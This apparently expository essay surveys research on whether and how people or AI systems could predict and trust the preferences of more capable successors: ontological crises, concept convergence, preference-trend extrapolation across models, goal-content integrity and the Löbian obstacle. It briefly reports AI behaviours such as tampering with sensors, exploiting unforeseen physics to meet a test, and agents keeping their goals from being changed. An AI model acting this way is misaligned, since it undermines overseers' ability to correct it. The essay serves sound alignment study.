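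Conitzer concludes that many approaches to alignment don't seem adequate for an AI that is to people roughly as people are to ants. He thinks the ones researchers can test today are the least likely to apply. He suggests that aligning such an AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. One of these problems is whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a machine that could discover them.

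He assumes that each kind of alignment in the memoirs is technically possible and asks only whether anyone would want it. He takes no position on whether an AI ought to serve people. He doesn't argue that the task is hopeless, or that current research is worthless, since that research may suit less extreme systems.

The analogy depends on how much people are like ants. Ants can't learn what a fungus is, but people have learned many concepts their ancestors lacked. Conitzer considers whether people could, with time and help, learn to understand everything that matters and so give useful opinions on a superintelligence's plans. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists can still state the theory, teach it and calculate with it, whereas ants can't reason about antifungals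 at all.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent when it learns that its picture of the world was wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the motion of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic, and perhaps don't appear at all, it needs a new way to tell which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

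A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which mean the same in every model. De Blanc rejects this because people want the machine to change the world, and a machine whose goal depends only on its readings may tamper with them.

His own method looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map can assign a new state to several old states with different probabilities. If U(o) is how good the old state o was, then the new state s is worth the average over the old states it maps to:

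U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

To find φ, the method works as follows:

1. Describe each model by its states, where each action leads from each state, and what the sensors show there.
2. Propose a map φ from new states to old ones, and a second map ψ from old states to new ones.
3. Take a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back with ψ. Compare this with what the new model predicts for the same action.
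4. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the sensor readings as well.
5. Adjust φ and ψ until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and it got stuck at several different answers. The best result from ten runs is below, with the values it implies for two possible goals.

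| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent in de Blanc's example wanted to stand at the right end, and the map gives the answer most people would expect. The answer is less clear for an agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3. That cell was both third from the left and next to the right end. These are now two different cells, and neither the old goal nor the method determines which one matters. Because the corridor is symmetrical, any map that assigns the new middle cell mostly to old cell 2 has a mirror image that assigns it mostly to old cell 3 and fits equally well. The two maps give the middle cell different values.

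Two maps can even fit perfectly and give opposite goals. Suppose the agent's old model has two states, one where a sealed box holds a diamond and one where it holds glass. The agent can't open the box or change its contents, and the box looks the same either way. The new model also has two states, P and Q, which the agent can't tell apart by anything it does or sees. One map matches P with the diamond and Q with the glass, while the other does the reverse, and neither has any mismatch. An agent that wants the box to hold a diamond will hope for P under the first map and Q under the second.

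A real agent would usually have more information to work with. The physicists who explained heat by the motion of molecules also explained what temperature is, so their theory showed how the old concepts related to the new ones. But some concepts have no counterpart in a better theory. Conitzer mentions an AI that serves people who care about what happens to ghosts, and that realises ghosts don't exist.

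De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also can't value a new state above the best old one, because each new state's value is an average of the old states' values. If the best thing the ants could conceive of was a safe anthill, the method could never rank a voyage to the stars above it.

The method also requires both models. A predictor trying to work out what a stronger agent would want has only its own, so it can't take the first step. An AI whose successor will think in new concepts has the same problem, and would have to leave the translation of its goals to the successor.

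### Whether different minds find the same concepts

This would matter less if the stronger agent's concepts were mostly familiar. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts, because the concepts reflect how the environment is organised. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. Wentworth and Lorell add that researchers find many apparently human concepts inside neural networks.

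Wentworth and Lorell prove that a certain kind of concept must carry over from one agent to another. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature is the same throughout the gas, so anyone can work it out by examining any one region closely. Once they know it, further details of that region don't help them predict the others. Suppose another agent makes the same predictions about these regions, and its concepts fully explain what the regions have in common. Temperature is part of what they have in common, so that agent's concepts must be enough to determine it. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

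So if the quantum model of de Blanc's machine makes the same predictions about the gas, the machine's goal of keeping a certain temperature will still make sense. But the guarantee covers only the concepts the weaker agent already has, and a stronger agent is likely to have new concepts about the things it predicts better. In Conitzer's memoirs, the humans know what anteaters and anthills are, but the ants' trouble comes from things they have no concept for. The theorem also doesn't show that concepts such as fairness or a good life meet its conditions.

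The evidence from neural networks is disputed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that two networks represent the same things, and cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as challenging the hypothesis on technical grounds. Networks trained on human writing could also have learned human concepts from it, without any tendency to find them independently.

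Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network.

Other chess results are less encouraging. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), looked for six human concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. From the early layers, they could tell with up to 85% accuracy whether a position contained a concept. In the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, accuracy was typically 50% to 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes "alien" as it gets closer to a decision. But the deeper layers may only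 be discarding information that isn't needed to pick a move.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Even if a stronger agent has unfamiliar concepts, people might be able to learn them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Researchers studying AlphaZero represented each concept as a direction in its internal activity along which its chosen line of play scored higher than the lines it rejected. They then used a few example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could explain them too well.

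In one of the resulting puzzles, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain. The sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn hadn't moved.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

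| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves, and describe no comparison group that could rule this out.

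Even so, the result is evidence against comparing people to ants, at least in chess. The grandmasters seem to have learned ideas that centuries of human chess had not produced, from a few examples and without any explanation in words. But the study tested only concepts that another chess network had learned quickly, so it reveals little about the ones that Schut and colleagues filtered out. Chess is also an easier case than ants and spaceships, because a new chess concept is a new way of grouping positions that every player can already write down.

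The grandmasters had the same goal as AlphaZero, which was to win. They learned better ways to reach it, so the study shows that people can come to understand some of a stronger agent's instrumental preferences. It doesn't show that they could learn a new concept of what is worth wanting for its own sake. The grandmasters also needed solved puzzles to learn from, and AlphaZero could supply as many as they had time for. The improved humans of CEV can't supply any examples because they don't exist.

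A grandmaster who doubts the queen sacrifice can play the position out many times and see who wins. If a stronger agent taught people a new concept of what to value, and they came to want something they had never had a word for, they would have no such way to check it, just as Carlsmith's altruist has none after he has read the novel.

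## Extending trends in preferences beyond the measured range of ability

An AI might be able to predict an improved Fred's wishes without modelling his mind. It could survey many people, measure how their wishes vary with knowledge or intelligence, and extend the trend to somebody more capable than any of them. In 2004 Christian Rovner asked Yudkowsky whether CEV worked this way, with the wishes of present and past humans as the data. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual, but that many of the details might turn out not to matter, because they only added spread or because people's wishes didn't agree on them.

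A predictor can use a trend without being able to explain it. If people who know more about prisons reliably want shorter sentences, a predictor can expect a better-informed Fred to want them too, without following the arguments that persuaded the others. It doesn't need the stronger agent's ability, because it doesn't have to reproduce the stronger agent's reasoning. But it does need some reason to think the trend continues beyond the people in whom it was observed.

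### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists use a version of this method to estimate how people would vote, or which policies they would favour, if they were better informed. They call the results *enlightened preferences*. The method has four steps:

1. Ask people what they choose, record traits such as age, income and occupation, and score how much they know about politics.
2. Use regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, to estimate how choices depend on traits and knowledge together. The same knowledge may move a rich person and a poor person in different directions.
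3. Keep everyone's traits as they are, but give everyone the top score for knowledge, and calculate what each person would then choose.
4. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones.

Suppose that a survey covers equal numbers of nurses and farmers, and that a quarter of each group is well informed.

| | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Support in the whole group | Predicted support at full information |
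|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 70% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Farmers | 40% | 60% | 55% | 40% |

Overall support is 55% before and after the calculation because the two groups moved by 15 percentage points in opposite directions. But nurses and farmers, who seemed to agree before, now disagree.

Larry Bartels found a milder form of this in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), which covered six American presidential elections. He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. Much of this cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus applied the method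 to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). He found that informed opinion tended to be more liberal on social questions such as abortion, and less favourable to government intervention in the economy.

These studies compare different people, so they don't directly show what would happen if one person learned more. People who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey didn't record, such as their temperament or their friends. Martin Gilens avoided this problem in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by giving facts to randomly chosen respondents. Those who learned that crime had fallen were less keen to spend money on prisons, and those who learned how little the government spent on foreign aid were less keen to cut it. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew the most about politics.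 So even the most knowledgeable respondents were not fully informed, and their opinions still changed when they learned more.

In these studies "full information" means the highest score on a scale, which some respondents reached. The method predicts what a voter would want if he knew as much as the best-informed people who resemble him. Sometimes there are very few such people. If hardly anyone who left school at 14 gets the top score, the prediction for that group relies more on the formula than on the data. The method covers a modest version of CEV's "knew more", but not an improved Fred who knows or understands more than anyone in the survey.

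### How the error grows

To predict that Fred, somebody would have to extend the fitted line past the last data point. Suppose a researcher tests 100 people on an ability scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and fits a straight line relating their ability to some preference. The uncertainty about the height of the line at ability x, called its standard error, is

SE(x) = σ √(1/100 + (x − 100)² / (100 × 15²))

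The standard error is 0.1σ at 100, about 0.22σ at 130, and about 0.94σ at 240, where σ is the typical distance between an individual's answer and the line. It grows because a small error in the slope shifts the line more the further it extends.

For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, σ is about 50 percentage points, so the error at 240 is about 47 points and the prediction is useless. The researcher can fix this by testing more people. With 10,000, the error falls to under five points.

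The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line up to 240. The table below shows three ways support for a policy might depend on ability.

| Ability | Straight line | Curve that levels off | Curve that turns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 130 | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| 160 | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| 240 | 97% | 87% | 38% |

Between scores of 70 and 130, where about 95% of people fall, the three curves never differ by more than three percentage points. At 240, they range from near-unanimous support to a clear majority against. The third curve turns down at about 156, but the highest score among 100 people is usually about 138. Even with the survey of 10,000, the researcher would barely be able to detect that this curve isn't straight. If she assumed a straight line, she would report 97% support at 240, give or take five percentage points,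 but the true figure would be 38%.

A much larger survey would detect that bend, but not one that begins above 160, where only about one person in 30,000 scores. The scale also stops being meaningful at very high scores. IQ scores express a person's rank in the population, and a score of 240 would belong to fewer than one person in 10²⁰. That rank doesn't determine how much cleverer the person would be than somebody at 160. Stretching or squeezing the top of the scale would turn a straight trend line into a curve without changing the people tested.

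### Preferences across AI models

AI language models vary more widely in ability than people do, and researchers can ask them all the same questions. Whenever a more capable model appears, researchers can also check whether a trend in the answers continues.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They put each question several times, with the options in both orders, because an undecided model often just picks whichever option has a particular letter. They then gave each outcome a value μ and a variance v, which allows for inconsistent answers, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the choices:

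P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)) )

The function Φ turns the gap between two values into a probability. For example, if the values differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

These numbers fitted larger models' preferences better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in under 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them. Larger models' values were also more alike, a trend that Mazeika and colleagues call *utility convergence*. More capable models gave lower values to outcomes in which they gained power by coercion, and to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. The value models gave to non-coercive power showed no trend with capability.

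Someone might extend trends like these to a superintelligence, but a model's consistent choices among fixed options may reveal little about what it would choose when the options change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders", each made of seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. If a model prefers a cure for a mild disease to a new park, it should also prefer a cure for a severe disease to the park. They compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder outcome never fell as that outcome improved.

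| GPT-5.4 version, smallest first | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent, and every version did better when allowed to reason before answering. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, but the results still don't support a steady rise in coherence with size. The older measure may have little room left to rise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to the choices of seven newer models, and those values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B was 93.6%, slightly higher than for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model many times larger.

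It is also unclear how much these choices reveal about what a model will do. Mazeika and colleagues found that, when they asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models named their highest-valued outcome more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that the fitted values predicted further choices but did not work as incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences depend on its deployment setting. Mazeika and colleagues had found them stable across translations, rewordings and long software logs, but those changes mostly leave the model's role unchanged.

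### Why models become more alike

If more capable models want increasingly similar things, a predictor might hope to infer what still more capable models will want. Whether this works depends on why the models are converging. If better reasoners are discovering the same answers, a still better reasoner would probably discover them too. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models are alike because they learned from overlapping text. In that case, we would have no reason to expect a successor trained in some other way to share their preferences.

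Newer studies find that models converge in several kinds of judgement. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models mark in web documents with those that people had highlighted for their own purposes. Nakayashiki and Watanabe both work for Glasp, whose service lets people highlight web pages. On their scale, two readers agree at about 0.04. Two models from 2024 agree at 0.056 and two from 2026 at 0.178, but no model agrees with readers detectably more than another reader does. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also recorded predictions before testing four models released after they had finished their analysis. As predicted, the new models agreed with readers no better than readers do with each other, although they agreed closely with the leading older models.

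That forecast about more recent models was correct, but it extended only one step ahead and concerned only which passages are worth marking. The result also counts against the more hopeful explanation of convergence, at least for this task. If the models were getting better at finding what readers care about, they should have moved towards the readers as well as towards each other.

The way developers train their models explains some of the similarity. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to questions with many equally good ones. When the models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". The models that gave the most common answers were generally major companies' assistants that had undergone heavy post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful product. Conformity rose from release to release in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen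 families, but Claude's fifth generation reversed the trend. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered over successive generations. Post-training also narrowed the spread of a model's values and moved their centre in a direction that varied between models.

A trend across a series of models reflects training data and developers' decisions as well as ability. This makes a successor harder to predict, because its developers may change any of these. Some values may also have no trend to extend. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relation between a model's size and how readily it endorsed limits on rights, in three families of models with three sizes each.

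Where there is a trend, the choice of curve matters, as it did in the survey. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 model versions dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and measured how far their priorities were from the average of millions of human answers. The models had from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The distance shrank in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people.

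This formula accounted for 50% of the variation between models, while a logarithmic curve accounted for 47%. They fit the data nearly equally well but differ beyond it. Under Takemoto's formula, the distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Under the logarithmic curve, it reaches zero at some finite size and then becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

Neither curve could show what a model with better moral judgement than people would prefer. The scale measures closeness to the average human answer, so a model that disagreed with people because its judgement was better would score worse. A lower score could therefore reflect either better judgement or an ordinary failure.

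### Trends that reversed

Trends sometimes reverse as models grow. In 2022 a competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, identified eleven tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, using models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM on the same tasks. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the competition.

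Only four of the eleven tasks still showed a decline. On six, performance fell up to a certain model size and then rose, and on the remaining task it rose throughout. Someone who had extended the eleven downward trends to PaLM would have been wrong about the direction of seven.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts from the real one. For example, one prompt tells the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9. A small model can only guess, while a medium-sized one can do the sum, gets 1,107, and answers 1. A large enough model should follow the instruction and ignore the sum, although PaLM still did poorly on this task. If the explanation is right, no amount of data from small and medium-sized models would have been enough to predict the reversal, because the ability that caused it appeared only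 in larger ones.

Performance can also improve with model size and then decline. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the competition's own report, describes this pattern on a task involving hidden instructions in a text.

These tasks measured performance, and the models are now old. Nobody has shown that preferences reverse in the same way, but the same mechanism could apply to them. A person who learns a little economics may start to oppose a policy because of the one argument he understands, then support it again once he learns enough to see where that argument fails. A survey of only beginners and people who knew a little would show support falling with knowledge.

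### Text from the human range

A language model trained on writing by people of many different abilities could be asked to write as somebody more intelligent than any of them, which is a more flexible way to extrapolate than fitting a line. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a forum essay from about 2023, argues that this would work only a short way beyond the abilities of those people. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) A model of any size learns to imitate the writers in its training data, almost none of whom have an IQ above 160. The essay estimates that a model could extrapolate accurately to 180 "probably", to 200 "maybe", and to 220 "perhaps". It allows 240 for the sake of argument.

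These numbers are guesses. The essay's explanation of why extrapolation is hard is more useful. We can easily predict that a cleverer writer will solve the same problems faster, and fairly easily predict that he will reliably solve those that others solve only sometimes. Predicting what he will do with problems that nobody in the data could solve is much harder, and predicting how his new abilities will combine is harder still. The hardest task is to imagine somebody who grew up among equals and had teachers as clever as himself. The Maia chess networks showed a small version of this limit, since their accuracy fell for players rated above those in their training games.

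This suggests that a model could predict the preferences of a wiser Fred who applies familiar considerations more carefully, but would have much more trouble if he changed his mind because of a consideration that no writer has thought of.

The essay considers going further in stages. The simulated writers with an IQ of 240 could produce new text for developers to train the next model on. The essay estimates that this model would need at least 2.4 times as many parameters as one that simulates an IQ of 100, and therefore 2.4 times as much text. Each piece would also take 2.4 times as much computation to write. Producing all the text would take nearly six times as much computation as simulating everything now on the internet, and each later stage would take even more.

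A postscript makes an exception for fields where a machine can check answers quickly and with little computation, such as mathematics and perhaps programming. In those fields, a model might generate its own training data and go far beyond the people it first learned from, because a proof checker can reject a simulated mathematician's false theorem before it enters the data. Nobody has a similar check for a mistaken view of what is worth wanting, so the next model would learn the mistake as evidence of what more intelligent people think.

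## Trusting a successor without predicting its choices

An AI that designs its own successor may not need to extrapolate a trend, because it can choose what the successor will want. A traffic AI that wants short journey times, for example, can build a replacement that wants the same thing. If the design works, the AI will know the replacement's final preference, however intelligent the replacement is.

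Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that most capable agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals unchanged, which he calls *goal-content integrity*. An agent judges possible futures by the goals it has now, and if its successor wants something else, the future will probably contain less of what the agent now wants. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an agent should change whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final ones.

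If every generation of AI passed on its final goals, people who knew the first AI's final goals would also know the hundredth's, even if they didn't understand anything it did. As Bostrom notes, this depends on designers being able to give an AI a goal it will stably pursue.

He also describes situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it. Others might care what its goals are, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them. It might delete part of a complicated goal that takes up memory and will almost never affect a decision. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose might become altruistic towards them, in the hope that they are doing the same. It might also have a goal about its own goals,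 such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves. (An agent that adopts new concepts may have to restate its goals too, as de Blanc's machine did.)

In most of these cases the agent picks the new goal itself, so it still knows what its successor will want. Bostrom suggests that people, by contrast, often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. An AI that didn't know its own final preferences precisely couldn't copy them into a successor.

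### Knowing that the transfer worked

Even an agent that knows its goals might fail to install them correctly in a successor. It could test the successor, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that good behaviour in tests isn't enough. They cite an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. Similarly, a successor may meet opportunities in the world that nobody thought to include in the tests.

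Small risks also add up over many generations. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. This is why much of the early research looked for proofs.

By Vinge's Principle, the agent can't predict exactly what its successor will do, so it can't prove the successor safe by checking its actions one at a time. It has to reason about them in general. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about minds, especially ones similar to the reasoner's own, whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they concluded from how it searched that it was trying to win. Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* looks for ways to make such reasoning reliable even when the successor is far more intelligent than the agent.

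In practice this means that the successor's actions may appear only inside a statement about all of them, such as:

For every action a, if the successor takes a, then it has proved that a is safe.

A designer might establish from the successor's code that it will take only actions it has proved safe, without knowing what any of those actions will be. But the designer wants the actions to be safe, and this is surprisingly hard to conclude even given that the successor will have proved them safe.

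### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple design for an AI that acts only on proofs. Applied to the traffic AI, it works as follows:

1. For every situation there is a fallback action, such as leaving the lights on their present timings.
2. A clever component called the suggester proposes some other action, and supplies a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)
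3. A checker goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the AI takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

The AI either takes the fallback or does something provably at least as good. An engineer who believes that the proof system proves only true statements can therefore be sure that the AI will do no worse than the fallback. Nobody has to trust the suggester, which may be a program that people don't understand.

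Suppose the AI wants to build a successor with the same checker and a better suggester. It needs its own proof that building this successor is at least as good as its fallback, so it tries to repeat the engineer's argument. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take only the fallback or actions the successor has proved to be as good. The AI then needs to infer that whatever the successor proves is true.

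If the AI had one of the successor's proofs, it could check every line and accept the conclusion. But the successor will write its proofs later, about situations that haven't come up yet, and the AI has to approve them all in advance. Otherwise the successor would have to submit each action to its less intelligent predecessor for approval.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be the formal system, the axioms and rules, that both the AI and its successor use for their proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement, within T, that T proves φ. Trusting the successor's proof of φ requires T to prove □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed when a system can do this:

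If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The theorem covers any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic. It follows in a few steps from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no such system can prove that it is free of contradictions:

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Make a new system S by adding to T the assumption that φ is false.
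2. S can prove that T doesn't prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, then assuming that φ is false can't lead to a contradiction. S can follow this argument, so S proves that S is free of contradictions.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S must then contain a contradiction. T therefore contradicts the assumption that φ is false, which means that T proves φ.

For the traffic AI, φ would be a claim such as "this action is at least as good as the fallback". If T proved, for every such claim, that the claim is true if T proves it, then T would prove every such claim, whatever the action or situation. The AI could then prove that turning every light green at once was at least as good as leaving the lights alone. If T proved the same thing for every statement, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1.

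So an AI that uses an ordinary consistent system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete the argument for building its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were looking for *tiling agents*, which approve building agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle arises even if the successor is no more intelligent than its designer. An AI facing it can't approve even a successor that differs from it only in some obviously harmless way.

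Fallenstein and Soares concede that no real agent will reason about the physical world by formal logic. But they think self-improving AIs will probably use logic when they need to be very sure of something about a successor's code. They also give a version of the problem that doesn't depend on logic.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later, so there is no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way every day, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent must trust its later selves enough to approve them, but not so much that it can leave everything to them. An AI using ordinary set theory avoids the paradox only because it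 can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

### Trust that runs out

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a chain of systems built on this fact. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ is T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and each later system adds the same axiom about the one before it. An AI that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

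After seven rewrites, the AI is left with T₀ and can't approve another. Each rewrite uses up one level, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. Starting from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites, but no more. Even if each successor were more intelligent than its predecessor in every other way, it would be able to prove less about the agents it builds.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a better chain in which every system justifies trust in the one *after* it, so the chain can continue indefinitely. This trust covers only claims that something checkable holds up to time t, for every t. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" fits this form, but "Somebody will press the button eventually" does not, because no amount of waiting could show it to be false. They sketch how an agent could still use the chain to compare total rewards, provided that rewards in the distant future count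 for little enough.

### One system with an unknown number

*Parametric polymorphism*, another approach from the same research, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a number, κ, whose value the system never specifies. In simplified form, the new axiom says:

If κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the traffic AI wants to prove that its lights will cause no crash for κ days. It checks today's timings itself and hands over to its successor tomorrow. The successor will act only if it has proved that there will be no crash for κ days from then. The AI can't conclude that this is true just because the successor proved it, but the axiom lets it believe something slightly weaker, that there will be no crash for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Together with today, that makes κ days. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, so the proof system doesn't get weaker with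 each handover.

The argument works for any value of κ, so an outside engineer can conclude that there will never be a crash, but the AI can't, because proving that κ is greater than zero would amount to proving its own system consistent. One benefit is that the AI won't put off pressing the button, since as far as it can prove, κ might be zero, in which case its successor's promises would guarantee nothing. For the same reason, though, an AI relying on this simple version couldn't prove that its successor would finish building a bridge.

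Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied a related method in a computer system for checking proofs, and their paper is among those reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). A forum post on open problems, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, argues that methods like these solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and that researchers hadn't clearly explained what they still found unsatisfactory. One of the post's concerns is *naturalistic* trust, which means roughly that an agent should be able to trust its own reasoning, or another agent's, on the same kind of evidence that would make it trust a thermometer, without a special axiom.

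### Confidence in place of proof

People rarely demand proof before they trust somebody. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be able to assign a high probability to its successor's conclusions without running into the obstacle that the theorem creates for proof-based trust.

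In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox returns in Christiano's system in almost the same form. Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could run the system.

Logical inductors, which set their probabilities like prices in a market, offer a more practical kind of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust property that comes to roughly this:

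P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose an inductor learns only that next year it will assign a mathematical conjecture a probability above 80%. It should then assign the conjecture a probability of at least about 80% today, even though it doesn't know what it will discover in the meantime. This is Vingean reflection applied to beliefs, because the inductor defers to a better-informed reasoner, its future self, whose arguments it can't yet follow.

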